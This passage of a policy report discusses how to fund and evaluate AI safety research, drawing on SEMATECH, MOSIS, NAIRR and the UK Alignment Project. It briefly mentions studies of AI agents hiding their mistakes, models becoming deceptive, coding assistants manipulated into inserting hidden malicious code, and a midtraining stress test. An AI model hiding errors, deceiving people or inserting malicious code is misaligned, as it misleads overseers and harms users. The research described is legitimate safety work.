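| The same, plus specialised chipmakers | 1993 | −1.5 | −0.7 |
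| The same, plus design-only companies | 1993 | −1.2 | +0.1 |
| Makers of a broad range of chips | 1998 | −2.3 | +1.2 |
| The same, plus specialised chipmakers | 1998 | −2.3 | −4.0 |
| The same, plus design-only companies | 1998 | −3.7 | −6.5 |

The figures in the third column are all negative, but those in the last column vary widely, and the two largest have margins of error bigger than the figures themselves. Flamm and Wang also tried a method that corrects a known bias in studies like theirs, which use last year's value to explain this year's over a short period. With that correction, they could no longer distinguish the effect from zero.

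Their objections to the theory matter more for anyone designing a programme. The formula assumes that the consortium's research is a *substitute* for a company's own, so companies do less research when the consortium does more. It could instead be a *complement*, which makes a company's own research more worthwhile. Suppose two companies each need the same $60 million of preliminary research before either can spend $40 million developing its own product, which would bring in $90 million. Alone, each would spend $100 million to earn $90 million, so neither starts. If they split the preliminary work, each spends $70 million and makes a profit. Sharing research is enough to raise the industry's spending from nothing to $140 million.

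A fall in spending does not rule out commitment either. Rivals do some research mainly to take customers from each other, and companies that plan together may drop it. Flamm and Wang also point out that a subsidy can be justified even when no knowledge leaks to rivals, because an inventor can rarely charge each customer what the invention is worth to them. So they reject Irwin and Klenow's inference that the subsidy was unnecessary because members spent less.

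Flamm and Wang are right about the logic, but their results do not justify the subsidy. They thought SEMATECH had reduced members' research somewhat, though they had limited trust in their numbers. Their estimates for separate periods don't settle whether these savings depended on federal money. The largest fall came in 1998, two years after the money ended, when larger companies counted more, but in 1989–1992 when all companies counted equally. Flamm and Wang say the only certainty is that many members found SEMATECH worthwhile, since they went on paying after the government stopped. That doesn't show whether public money was necessary, though it may have been at the start, when some companies might not have joined without it.

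The best evidence for commitment may come from the equipment suppliers, who received much of SEMATECH's money from about 1990. Any extra research they did would not appear in the accounts of member companies such as Intel or Texas Instruments. Flamm and Wang found that suppliers in SEMATECH's partner organisation generally spent a little more on research than other suppliers, but the difference could have been due to chance.

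### Rates of return, share prices and faster chips

Link, Teece and Finan instead calculated members' rate of return on a sample of projects that SEMATECH had finished by April 1993. According to Flamm and Wang, member companies had never kept consistent records of their gains, so their survey answers were partly guesses. When a company would not guess, the study counted its benefit as zero, so the three economists thought their rate was probably too low.

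Link and Finan's *Quantifying the private returns to collaborative research* explains why consortia were so rarely evaluated. Managers of consortia and their member companies expected an evaluation to be cumbersome and not very rigorous, so they avoided it. Years later, *SEMATECH's collaborative model*, in Silicon Semiconductor, reported a SEMATECH strategist's claim that members earned a much higher return, 540% a year on their investment.

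Even a reliable rate of return would not measure what public money added. It measures how much members gained, and companies that gain a lot have a strong reason to pay for the research themselves. A consortium that really returned 540% a year would therefore be a poor candidate for a subsidy.

A 1996 doctoral dissertation by Horrigan, which Flamm and Wang describe, examined share prices on the days when SEMATECH announced technical results. Shares rose strongly in members that both made chips and used them in their own products, such as IBM and Hewlett-Packard, but hardly moved in companies that mainly sold chips, such as Intel. Some non-members' shares seemed to rise too. Irwin and Klenow's data omit the companies that gained most on this measure, so the main study of SEMATECH may have missed the members that benefited most.

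Flamm (2009), in *Economic Impacts of International R&D Coordination*, measured how fast chip technology improved. Chipmakers had introduced a new generation of manufacturing technology about every three years, and in the mid-1990s, with SEMATECH's shared roadmap, they began to do so every two. Microprocessor prices, adjusted for quality, fell by about 40% a year from 1991 to 1995 and by 62% a year over the next four years. Flamm attributes roughly half of the fall in the late 1990s to cheaper manufacturing, and perhaps a sixth to a third of that half, or about 8–17% of the total, to the faster cycle.

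This is a large benefit, and much of it reached people who never paid SEMATECH anything. But Flamm accepts that stronger competition also pushed companies to move faster, so the roadmap does not account for all of it. He was also one of the officials who devised the policy of opening SEMATECH to foreign companies. Public funding deserves some credit for the benefit, since the government was still helping to pay for SEMATECH when the industry issued its first official roadmap in 1994. But that roadmap was still based on a three-year cycle, and the one based on a two-year cycle came out in 1997, after federal funding had ended.

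### When Japanese consortia worked

SEMATECH is a single case, while Japan's government sponsored well over a hundred research consortia between 1980 and 1992. In *Japanese Research Consortia*, Branstetter and Sakakibara (1997) found that companies that often took part in them spent more on research and got more out of that research, whereas Irwin and Klenow had found that SEMATECH's members spent less.

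Five years later, in *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?*, Branstetter and Sakakibara asked what made some consortia better than others. They had usable data on about 145. Japan's patent office identified the kinds of patent that matched each consortium's goals. Branstetter and Sakakibara then counted how many of these each company applied for before, during and after it took part, and did the same for similar companies that had not taken part.

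Once a consortium began, both participants and outsiders patented more in these fields. The government may have chosen fields that were about to grow anyway, or knowledge may have spread from participants to outsiders. An evaluator who looked only at participants would have credited the consortia with all of the participants' increase in patenting. Participants' patenting did increase more than outsiders', but the gain was only about 5% in the strictest comparison, which used patents granted in the United States.

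Their lead also shrank after about six years, then grew again around the time many consortia ended. Many of these consortia owned the patents from their joint research. Branstetter and Sakakibara suspect that companies held back useful discoveries until their consortium closed, so they could patent them in their own names.

To find out which designs worked, they compared the same company's results in different consortia:

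- Companies did better alongside partners with similar patents, who had more to teach them.
- They did somewhat worse alongside direct competitors, though this result was less reliable.
- Consortia that did more basic research did better, according to a survey of the participants' research managers.
- Central laboratories made no clear difference, and neither did a bigger budget.

Branstetter and Sakakibara did not know how each consortium divided its money, so they assumed that it spent equal amounts on each company in each year. Errors in that assumption could hide a real effect of budgets. Patents are also only a rough measure of useful research, and managers who were pleased with a project may have remembered it as more basic than it was.

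SEMATECH broke two of these rules. Its members were direct competitors, and it spent about 80% of its research money on projects meant to give usable results in one to three years, according to *Models for an Ultraviolet-C Research and Development Consortium*. Companies do such short-term work anyway, so a consortium that funds it is most likely to replace their own research.

### Which hypothesis fits safety research

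How much private research public money displaces depends mostly on how much the companies are already doing. A company cannot cut research it was not doing, so its spending before the programme is the most that public money can displace.

Frontier developers already test whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon, and each builds many of its own tests. Sharing tests is likely to have the effect that the sharing hypothesis predicts. Suppose six developers each spend £10 million a year on this testing. Each pays £2 million into a consortium and the government matches the total, so the consortium spends £24 million. If usefulness is 0.25, its work is worth £6 million to each developer.

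| | Developer's own testing | Total with dues | Effective testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the consortium | £10 million | £10 million | £10 million |
| If sharing is right | £4 million | £6 million | £10 million |
| If commitment is right | £10 million | £12 million | £16 million |

The consortium would publish the same tests and an equally good annual report in either case. Evaluators could tell only from the developers' own budgets whether the government's £12 million paid for more testing or saved the developers a total of £24 million.

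The savings could still be worth having. Smaller companies and governments could use the shared tests, and a developer might spend what it saved on other safety work. But duplication is more valuable in safety than in chipmaking, because one developer's test may catch a danger that another's misses. That safeguard is lost if everyone uses the same test. A consortium should therefore expect its members to keep some tests of their own.

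Commitment fits research that developers have little commercial reason to do, such as preparing for rare catastrophes that would mostly harm people outside the company. Public money displaces little private spending here because developers spend little on such research. The risk is that nobody uses the results, and a company with so little interest in the subject may also not send its best people.

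Shared tools may complement developers' own research, as in Flamm and Wang's example of the two companies. For instance, free software that makes a model's internals easier to study could lead developers to do more interpretability research. An evaluator who saw the developers' spending rise might credit the wrong programme, so the funder should ask which projects used the software.

A funder would do better to match only a developer's safety spending above a baseline, set as a share of the company's total research staff or compute, than to make developers promise not to cut that spending. A promise to maintain a fixed sum means little when a company's budget is growing very quickly, and companies can relabel almost any work on a model's reliability as safety.

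### What to record from the first day

Most of the problems with the SEMATECH studies arose because nobody had collected the necessary data in time. Irwin and Klenow had to use published accounts, which do not separate manufacturing research from everything else. If the government had asked each member every year for its spending on manufacturing research, which Webre estimated in 1987, the economists could have seen directly whether members cut that spending.

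| What to record | When | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Each participant's own spending, staff and GPU-hours on the subject | For the three years before, then every year | Whether public money replaced private money |
| What each applicant would do without the grant | In the application | A prediction to check against what rejected applicants do |
| Reviewers' scores for every applicant | At selection | Who was nearly chosen |
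| How well the best existing methods do on a fixed test | Before the first grant | Progress during the programme |
| Who uses the results, including people outside the programme | Every year, until five years after the end | Spillovers |

Narrowly rejected applicants are the most useful comparison for a grant fund. If the cut-off is 70 out of 100, researchers who scored 69 and 71 are probably about equally good, so later differences between them are mostly due to the grant. Suppose 18 of the 30 researchers just above the cut-off produce a method that others use, and 12 of the 30 just below it do so with money from elsewhere. The grants would then have added about 6 successes, but a fund that counted only its own projects would claim 18.

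Sixty researchers are too few to be sure of the difference, which is 20 percentage points with a margin of error of about 25 points either way. With 100 on each side, the margin would shrink to about 14. To reach that number, a fund would have to keep the same scoring system over several rounds and combine them. It should also ask applicants to agree in advance to a short follow-up survey, because rejected ones have little reason to reply. Where reviewers cannot separate a group of good proposals, the fund could choose among them by lottery, which avoids the problem that Irwin and Klenow had with companies that chose to join.

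The fund should also choose its measures of success carefully. Researchers can delay or hurry papers, just as Japanese companies apparently delayed patents, so the fund may reward the wrong people if it stops counting on the programme's last day. Evidence of use is harder to manipulate. A fund could record whether a developer ran a funded test before releasing a model, whether the test found a fault, and whether another group got the same result. If the programme publishes its results, rejected applicants and non-members will use them too. The gap between them and the participants will then be smaller than the programme's real effect, so the evaluator should report outsiders' use separately.

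The records have to be easy to keep, or participants will avoid keeping them, as SEMATECH's members did. One page a year from each participant would cover most of the table. Someone outside the programme should hold the data and let other researchers rerun the analysis, keeping company figures confidential where necessary. Flamm and Wang found the errors in the main study of SEMATECH only because they were given its data and code.

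None of these comparisons will work for a consortium of frontier developers, because there are too few developers. The funder can compare projects instead. If a consortium wants ten tests and can afford to build five this year, it could draw lots to choose which five to start and delay the rest for two years. If the developers have built three of the five delayed tests themselves by then, they would probably have built about three of the funded ones without funding too. Ten projects give only a rough answer, and the consortium should start anything urgent without a draw. But after two years it would have an estimate of what its money added, while the first published estimate for SEMATECH came nine years after that consortium began.

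## Providing shared computing: from chip fabrication for universities to the National AI Research Resource

Public money for a consortium can replace research that the members would have paid for anyway. Shared equipment carries less of this risk, because most of its users could never afford to buy it themselves. Problems tend to come later, when the equipment ages or the agency no longer wants to pay for what now looks like a utility.

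### How MOSIS made chips for universities

In the late 1970s a professor could design a chip but had almost no way to get it made. Manufacturers had no reason to interrupt production for a handful of chips, and the masks, the stencils that print each layer of a circuit, cost tens of thousands of dollars a set. Lynn Conway, who later ran Strategic Computing day to day, and Carver Mead of the California Institute of Technology worked out design rules simple enough for students to use. In late 1979 Conway, then at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, tested a shared production run. Designers at a dozen universities sent in 82 designs over the ARPANET and had finished chips about a month after the deadline.

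DARPA turned the trial into a permanent service in 1981. The Information Sciences Institute at the University of Southern California ran it under the name MOSIS, short for Metal Oxide Semiconductor Implementation Service. It worked like this:

1. A researcher drew a circuit that followed MOSIS's published rules, such as the minimum width of a wire.
2. The researcher sent the design over the network as a file in a standard format, and software checked the file.
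3. MOSIS staff arranged many designs side by side on one set of masks.
4. A commercial factory made a batch of wafers from those masks. Test patterns on each wafer showed whether the factory had done its job properly.
5. MOSIS had the wafers cut up and the chips packaged, then posted each researcher a few copies, usually within two or three months.

Suppose the masks and one batch of wafers cost $50,000, whatever the masks contain. A researcher with the only design on the wafers pays the full $50,000. If 50 researchers share the wafers, with one design each, each pays $1,000 and still gets several chips, because a batch contains many wafers. Shared designs had to be small and use a standard process, so researchers who wanted to experiment with the manufacturing itself had to get their chips made another way.

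MOSIS worked because its rules separated the design of a chip from its manufacture. Researchers didn't need to know which factory would make their chips, and factories didn't have to reveal their processes. MOSIS could also change suppliers without asking users to learn a new system. Factories gained a single customer that placed regular orders and handled all the paperwork.

Because the chips were cheap, students could risk making mistakes in their designs. Within a few years more than 100 universities were teaching chip design with Mead and Conway's methods. Teams at Stanford and Berkeley used the service to make early versions of simpler, faster processors, and companies including MIPS and Sun later sold processors based on this work.

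### Why DARPA found MOSIS hard to defend

Roland and Shiman call MOSIS "invisible infrastructure" in their history of Strategic Computing. DARPA's managers competed for money by promising breakthroughs, but a good year for MOSIS looked much like the year before. The service had no final milestone at which DARPA could declare success. Its users made the discoveries, and they had less and less reason to mention the service as it became routine. DARPA also prefers to hand over working technology and move on to something riskier.

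The NSF helped pay for university users, and MOSIS later earned much of its income from companies. That kept it running, but a service that depends on paying customers may neglect users who can't pay, including the students MOSIS was meant to serve.

A public facility for AI safety research would run into the same problem, so it should belong to an agency whose job includes running facilities. Each year it should publish measures such as the number of projects, the average wait and the cost per project. A short survey asking users what they would have done without the facility would show how much it added, which MOSIS's supporters could only assert.

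### The exascale project and its measurable target

The US Department of Energy had an easier case to make for its *exascale* computers, machines that do a billion billion calculations a second, because anyone could check whether they reached that speed. Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, did so in May 2022 on the standard speed test, which measures how fast a computer solves a huge set of equations.

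The department kept the machines and the software in separate budgets. It bought Frontier and two other machines for roughly $500–600 million each, while the $1.8 billion Exascale Computing Project prepared the software they would run. About $258 million of the project's money went to six technology companies for hardware research, and the companies had to pay at least 40% of the work's total cost. Most of the rest paid for about two dozen scientific applications and some 70 general software packages. The department therefore spent roughly as much on making the machines useful as on the machines themselves. DARPA did much less of this in the 1980s, which is one reason so many of Strategic Computing's parallel machines were hard to use.

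The project also set its target by scientific work done rather than raw speed. Its managers measured how much work existing scientific programs did on the best machines of about 2016, and required at least half of a chosen group of them to do 50 times as much on the new ones. WarpX, which simulates particle accelerators, did about 500 times as much. Raw speed would have been a poor guide because Frontier reaches only about 1% of its headline speed on another standard test, in which the data are scattered across its memory.

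Buying from more than one supplier protected the schedule. In 2015, Argonne National Laboratory ordered its machine, Aurora, from Intel for delivery in 2018. Intel dropped the planned processor, the department rewrote the contract to ask for an exascale machine in 2021, and Aurora did not reach exascale until 2024. Software teams had a working machine in the meantime because Frontier used AMD chips.

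Exascale machines suit a small number of very large projects. In its 2026 awards, INCITE, the programme that allocates much of the time on them, gave one nuclear physics project 1 million node-hours on Frontier and 1.2 million on Aurora (INCITE, 2026). A *node* is one of the computers that make up the machine. Each has four GPUs on Frontier and six on Aurora, so the project received about 11 million GPU-hours.

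### Supercomputer centres for many users

The NSF started its supercomputing programme in response to researchers' needs. In the early 1980s a panel led by mathematician Peter Lax warned that American academics had almost no access to supercomputers. The NSF opened five centres in 1985 and 1986, in San Diego, Illinois, Cornell, Princeton and Pittsburgh, and let researchers from any university apply for time.

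Some of the centres' most important results had little to do with their computers, and a count of scientific papers would have missed them. The NSF built a network so that researchers could use the centres from their own universities, and it became the backbone of the early Internet. In 1993 programmers at the Illinois centre released Mosaic, the first widely popular web browser.

The Princeton centre shows the risk of tying a facility to one supplier. It bought its supercomputer from ETA Systems, which was closed by its parent company in 1989, and the NSF stopped funding the centre soon afterwards.

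Coordinating many machines costs money too. The NSF paid the Illinois centre and 18 partners $110 million over five years to run a common system of access and support (Zverina, *National Science Foundation Awards $110 Million for XSEDE 2.0 Program*). Its successor, ACCESS, began with $52 million (Dillon, 2022, *Continuing the Mission to Democratize 'ACCESS' to Cyberinfrastructure*). NSF slides published by NJEdge (2026), a university network in New Jersey, list $249 million for the agency's computing office in fiscal 2025 and more than 25,000 researchers and students as users, or about $10,000 per user.

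The National Academies' *NSF Cyberinfrastructure in an Age of Change and Challenge* (2026) found that the number of users and the cost of hardware were both rising faster than public investment. It advised the NSF to concentrate on what researchers need most and can't get from their own universities. This is a sensible test of whether any shared facility adds to what researchers would otherwise have.

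### The National AI Research Resource

By 2020 many academics thought that AI research needed its own computing facility, because companies were training models that no university could afford. Congress ordered a plan, and the final report of the NAIRR Task Force (2023) proposed a National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) at an estimated cost of $2.6 billion over six years.

Congress did not provide the money for the National AI Research Resource, so the NSF launched a pilot on 24 January 2024 with resources it could borrow. NSF's *Democratizing the future of AI R&D* (2024) described the pilot as a first step towards a shared national system. By 2025, another 14 federal agencies and 28 private partners were contributing computing time, data, models and software. Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure* names Nvidia, Microsoft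 and OpenAI among the partners and reports that the pilot was due to expire in January 2026.

The pilot had connected over 400 research teams and educators after 18 months and over 600 teams after two years. In September 2026 the NSF counted more than 800 research projects, while the San Diego Supercomputer Center counted about 900 teams, including educators. These counts measure demand, but not how much computing each team got or what the teams would have done without it.

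On 1 September 2026 the NSF announced an operations centre to replace the pilot's improvised management. The San Diego Supercomputer Center leads it with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem with the Launch of the NSF NAIRR* (Bruch, 2026) reports that the centre's award, number 2616251, is $35 million for five years. The NSF's call for proposals, *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), had offered a single award of up to that amount and period.

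That comes to $7 million a year, about a third of what the NSF paid for XSEDE's second phase. The money pays for the centre to run a website where researchers apply, train and help users, and deal with the organisations that supply the machines. It doesn't pay for supercomputers or research, so NAIRR's capacity will still depend on the NSF's existing machines and on what companies and other agencies contribute. The task force had wanted about $430 million a year, mostly for the resources themselves. The NSF will review the centre's performance after two years and may renew the award for another five.

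In August 2026, the NSF announced a separate programme that offers $100 million for state and regional computing hubs. *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent* (2026), by Granted, a company that sells grant-writing software, explains that this money pays for coordination and training, and that hub members have to supply the computers.

The names used to search for these programmes are also likely to change. According to NSF's *Super Intelligence*, the agency is replacing "AI" with "super intelligence" in its communications under an executive order of 29 September 2026. In *Building the Future of AI Accessibility*, Hoke (2026) already spells out NAIRR as the "National Architecture for Innovation, Research, and Resource-sharing".

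Some NAIRR projects study AI safety. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* describes a team at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette that tested whether someone could manipulate coding assistants into inserting hidden malicious code. It also describes the National Deep Inference Fabric, based at Northeastern University, which lets researchers study the internal workings of large language models.

The Deep Inference Fabric is the closest current equivalent to MOSIS. It keeps large *open-weight models* running on its own machines. The developers of these models publish the weights, which are the numbers learned in training that determine how a model behaves. Researchers send in small programs that record or alter a model's internal activity, and get the results back. A model with 400 billion weights takes up about 800 gigabytes, so it needs at least ten GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and 16 is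 more practical. Twenty teams sharing one copy need 16 GPUs instead of the 320 they would need for a copy each, although they may have to wait when several teams run large experiments at once.

### Britain and the European Union

Britain's AI Research Resource started with two machines. Isambard-AI in Bristol has 5,448 Nvidia GPUs, cost about £225 million and opened fully in July 2025. Dawn, in Cambridge, is smaller and uses about 1,000 Intel chips. The government has promised to expand the resource twentyfold by 2030. The AI Security Institute has priority access, so at least one safety organisation doesn't have to compete with every other user, but academics outside the institute have to apply like everyone else.

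The EU had chosen 19 sites for its AI Factories by October 2025. Each combines a supercomputer, in some cases an existing one, with staff who help people use it. The largest of these supercomputers, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 Nvidia GPUs. The EU created the factories mainly to help its start-ups and small companies compete, so these companies can apply for free computing time. The EU aims to decide on small requests within days. Safety researchers can apply through the calls for scientific projects, but the scheme has no separate track for safety.

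Britain and the EU own their computers, while NAIRR mostly coordinates computers that belong to others. Ownership costs more at the start, but it lets a government decide who uses the computers. A government that relies on donations has to accept whatever the donors offer, and donors can stop contributing.

### What a budget buys

The NSF's expansion of Expanse, a supercomputer in San Diego, gives a realistic price for publicly funded GPU time. The agency paid $5.3 million for 34 servers with four Nvidia H100 GPUs each, plus storage and two years of operation (Bruch, 2024). The 136 GPUs can supply 2.38 million GPU-hours in two years, at about $2.22 each. No machine is always busy, and if researchers use 70% of the time, each hour used costs about $3.18. The price falls if the machine runs for longer than two years.

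Three invented studies show how far the same $5.3 million would go.

**Testing a model through its interface.** Suppose a team wants to know whether AI agents hide their mistakes. It gives an agent 500 tasks, ten times each, and each attempt uses 200,000 *tokens*, the pieces of words that models read and write, for a total of a billion tokens. If the developer charges an average of $5 per million tokens, testing one model costs $5,000 and testing four costs $20,000. The team needs no GPUs of its own, but the same money would buy 9,000 GPU-hours on Expanse.

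**Interpretability on an open-weight model.** A team studies the internal activity of a model with 70 billion weights. The team runs eight GPUs, on two of Expanse's servers, continuously for 90 days, using 17,280 GPU-hours.

**Training models from scratch.** A team wants to know whether a certain kind of training text makes models more deceptive. It trains five models that differ only in how much of this text they read. Each has 7 billion weights and reads 2 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb estimates the calculations needed as six times the number of weights times the number of tokens:

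6 × 7 billion × 2 trillion = 8.4 × 10²²

An H100 in a well-run cluster performs perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ of these calculations a second, so one model takes about 58,000 GPU-hours. Allowing for failures and restarts raises this to 60,000, or 300,000 for all five models.

| Study | GPU-hours | Cost | Studies for $5.3 million | If the machine is 70% busy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing through the interface | None | $20,000 | 265 | 265 |
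| Interpretability | 17,280 | $38,000 | 137 | 96 |
| Training from scratch | 300,000 | $670,000 | 7 | 5 |

The costs in the third column are calculated for a machine that is always busy. The interface price is the least certain, and at five times that price the budget would cover 53 of those studies. The training study would also occupy the whole Expanse expansion for three months, whereas Isambard-AI could finish it in a few days.

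A funder would probably want a mixture. On these figures, 90 interface studies, 40 interpretability studies and two training studies cost about $4.7 million, which leaves 12% for repeating important results on newer models. But the funder has to decide on the mixture before it buys anything, because it can't pay developers for model access with supercomputer time. A facility that spends its whole budget on GPUs can't support interface studies, the cheapest kind, unless companies donate access.

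The training study's computing needs are also the easiest to reduce. Models with 700 million weights would need about a tenth of the computing, and if the effect doesn't appear in them, the funder may decide to stop there. As with Squires's prototypes, this works only if small models are a good guide to larger ones. Even the 7-billion-weight models are far smaller than frontier developers' best released models.

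Granted reports that Nvidia's contribution to NAIRR gives a team at least four servers for at least a month. At eight GPUs per server, the minimum is about 23,000 GPU-hours, which is enough for the interpretability study but only a thirteenth of what the training study needs. A few selected teams can also use thousands of newer GPUs at the NSF's largest facility. With 1,000 GPUs as fast as an H100, the training study would take 12 or 13 days.

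### Ageing hardware and slow queues

Computing equipment becomes outdated within a few years, whereas a telescope can be useful for decades. The National Academies pointed out in an earlier report that the commercial market, which is far larger than academic spending, changes both what researchers expect and what is economical to run. If a programme buys a large machine all at once, its users start with the newest equipment and end with old equipment.

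Suppose a facility has $20 million to spend on GPUs over five years, and each year's GPUs do 40% more work per dollar than the previous year's. One unit of capacity is what $5 million buys in the first year.

| Capacity in each year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spend $20 million in year 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 20 |
| Spend $5 million in each of years 1–4 | 1 | 2.4 | 4.4 | 7.1 | 7.1 | 22 |

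Spreading the purchases adds only 10% to the total computing, because the later GPUs have less time to work. The bigger advantage is that capacity grows along with researchers' needs, and the facility can change supplier or buy more interface access instead. The disadvantage is that the facility is very small in its first year, when a new programme needs to attract users. Renting computing for the first year or two could fill the gap.

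In 2014 a National Academies committee described a "double jeopardy" for researchers, who had to win a grant and then apply separately for computing time, according to HPCwire's *Report Assesses NSF Supercomputing Strategy* (2014). If 30% of applicants win the grant and half of those get the time they need, only 15% can do the work as planned. A researcher may also win one and lose the other, which wastes a grant or leaves a machine idle. Awarding computing time with the grant removes the second application.

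According to Granted, NAIRR's application is only three pages long, and reviewers decide by the end of the month after the monthly deadline. Researchers can request about three months to try out an idea or about 12 months for a full project. They still wait six to eleven weeks for a decision, depending on when in the month they apply. That is reasonable for most science but too slow for a team that wants to test a new model soon after its release. A safety programme could let one staff member approve small requests, perhaps up to 1,000 GPU-hours, within two days, and check a sample afterwards.

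### A reserved share for safety

Advancing AI interpretability, security and trust is one of NAIRR's four stated goals, but NAIRR doesn't allocate its computing by goal. Safety researchers compete for it with projects that have obvious public benefits, such as identifying crop pests or planning cancer treatment. Reviewers who are experts in medicine or agriculture may also have trouble judging a proposal about deception in language models.

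The simplest solution is to reserve a share of computing time for AI safety. If a facility like the Expanse expansion set aside 10% of its time, it would provide 238,000 GPU-hours over two years, enough for about 13 of the interpretability studies above but not for the training study. The share needs its own reviewers and a clear definition of safety research, or people will relabel ordinary reliability work to get into the shorter queue.

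The main objection to reserving time for safety research is that some of it may go unused while other scientists wait. This is a real problem, especially in a new programme with few applicants, but the facility could easily limit it by releasing any time that safety researchers have not claimed by the middle of each quarter. If time repeatedly goes unclaimed, either the reserved share is too large or the field lacks people and money rather than computers.

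NAIRR's rules would still exclude some safety work. Granted says that users must publish their results and that NAIRR posts a summary of each project with the researcher's name. Openness is a fair condition for free public computing, but it doesn't suit a study of whether models help people make weapons. That work needs a separate, secure facility.

### Computing without access to frontier models

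Shared computing alone does not let academics look inside a frontier developer's best model. The developer keeps the weights secret, partly because thieves could misuse them and partly because they are its main product. Researchers on a public machine can study open-weight models, which are usually some months behind, or pay to use a closed model through its interface. Interface tests show what a model does but not how. The developer can also restrict accounts or withdraw old models, and then nobody can repeat the experiment.

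Open-weight models are good enough for many questions. For instance, researchers can use one to first test a method for finding hidden instructions inside a model. Open-weight models are less useful for studying problems that appear only in the most capable models, or for checking a developer's claims about its own product.

MOSIS suggests a way to give outside researchers some access to proprietary models. The factories it used made chips for thousands of outside designers without revealing how their processes worked. Similarly, a developer could accept experiments in a standard format, run them on its own computers and return the results without releasing the model's weights. The Deep Inference Fabric already does this for open models, so the software exists. A public agency could pay for the computing and check that each experiment is legitimate, as MOSIS's staff checked each design.

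Two things would make this harder than MOSIS. Detailed records of a model's internal activity can reveal something about how the developer built it, so the developer would want to limit what researchers receive. The developer would also have a stake in the results. A chip factory had no reason to care whether a student's circuit worked, but a company might not want to run an experiment that could show its model deceiving people. The agency would therefore need a written agreement that lists the permitted reasons for refusing an experiment, such as security, and lets the agency publish every refusal. The agreement should also give the developer a fixed time to respond to a result, perhaps 30 days, but no right to block its publication.

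## Paying for alignment research through grants

Researchers can make little use of computing time without a salary, which grants provide. The main public fund for alignment research is Britain's Alignment Project. Its first round drew over 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The institute shortlisted 101 applications and in February 2026 announced awards to 60 projects in eight countries. The awards total £27 million, or about £450,000 a project.

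The projects vary a lot. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building an AI system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are using the theory of incentives to study AI, including when designers should make a system forget. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford want to make the outcome of training easier to predict.

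### Writing the call

The institute named two broad challenges and some priority areas, and said it was open to other ideas. A broad call brings in people like Bergemann and Morris, but it also encourages researchers to relabel their existing work. If they did, the funder would reject many proposals early on as irrelevant. If the call is too narrow, the funded projects will tend to rest on the same assumption.

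Companies already pay for a lot of alignment research, so a public call should target the work they leave out. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* assigns work that needs frontier models and a great deal of computing to companies, and theoretical and exploratory ideas to independent teams. In *Reflections on AISI*, Geoffrey Irving, formerly the institute's chief scientist, is more critical of company research. When he left Google DeepMind, he thought most of the safety research he cared about belonged inside companies. He now calls that "a bad take" and thinks groupthink helps keep company safety teams within a narrow range of strategies.

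Proposals had to meet five criteria: relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and a team likely to deliver. The UK AI Security Institute's *How to apply* defines innovation as going beyond incremental improvements. Read strictly, this definition rules out repeating someone else's experiment on a newer model, which is useful, unglamorous work that a public fund should pay for. A small separate competition for repeat studies would solve this.

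### Choosing reviewers

Research sponsors, who were staff at the UK AI Security Institute, read short expressions of interest and drew up the shortlist. Each shortlisted team then spent three or four weeks improving its proposal with a sponsor before a separate panel judged it. The institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) explains that the sponsors stayed off the panel so that they could not argue for teams they had coached.

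A two-stage application process saves applicants a lot of work. If a short form takes three days and a full application 15, applicants spent about 3,900 days, or 18 working years, on the round. If all 800 had written full applications, they would have spent 55 working years.

The independent panel made few of the decisions. Of about 740 rejections, 700 came at the first stage, and the timetable left one week between the deadline and the results. A sponsor who dislikes an approach can reject it at that stage. To check for this, the panel could read 30 rejected forms mixed with 30 shortlisted ones, without knowing which is which. If it rates the two groups equally, the first stage is selecting nearly at random.

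Unsuccessful applicants got no individual feedback, which is understandable with 800 of them. But reviewers could at least tick which of the five criteria a proposal failed, since newcomers from other fields need this feedback most.

In a small field, conflicts of interest are hard to avoid. Bengio sits on the fund's advisory board, and his organisation, LawZero, won a grant. The institute said it would consider conflicts from the first stage. Barring every adviser's organisation would exclude some of the strongest applicants, and publishing who withdrew from which decision would be enough. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) is a good model for declaring conflicts, because contributors from two companies state which recommendations could win their employers business.

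### Setting the terms and attaching computing

A grant of £450,000 pays for three or four people for a year. The timing caused more difficulty than the size. The institute recommended four to six months for projects it funded directly, and a year by default for the scheme as a whole. It expected work to start about two weeks after signing. Applicants objected that they could not hire anyone that fast, and the institute agreed to allow for recruitment. A fund that doesn't allow for it will mostly pay people who already have jobs rather than new hires.

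The institute pays monthly in arrears. A team with an average grant spends £37,500 a month, so if payment takes two months, it has to find £75,000. A university can do that, but a new non-profit may not be able to. The institute also ends the agreement if a researcher moves to another university. This will probably affect some of the best projects, since good researchers get job offers.

The funders also have different rules on publishing. Grantees own what they invent but must ask their funder about restrictions, and companies may receive venture capital in exchange for shares instead of a grant. Two teams in the same round could therefore have different rights to publish a bad result. A joint fund should have one rule for everyone, such as a right to publish after a short check for dangerous details.

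Amazon's cloud business and other providers supply computing credits, so grantees don't have to win computing time separately. But the credits don't give them access to unreleased models. Resolution, a non-profit that Irving and other former institute staff launched in 2026, expects that outside researchers may need strong security before companies share their newest systems. A £450,000 grant can't pay for that. Teams would then use older models without telling the funder, so the funder should ask which models each team planned to use and which it used.

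### Checking progress

Grantees typically speak to a sponsor every month, report progress against milestones and submit a final report, which the institute compares with the agreed outcomes. A team that can't finish and has no valid reason may have to return some of the money. These rules guard against waste, but they also encourage teams to promise only what they are sure they can deliver. A team that discovers in its third month that its idea is wrong should be able to say so and spend the rest of the grant showing why.

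One of the first published results is of this kind. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock et al., 2026), funded by the Alignment Project, examined *midtraining*, a prominent method for giving models good motives. In this method, developers have a model read many documents about how it should behave before they train it on particular tasks.

The team invented a game in which a model assigns ships to trade routes:

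1. One model read about 190 million tokens on following a charter of seven rules.
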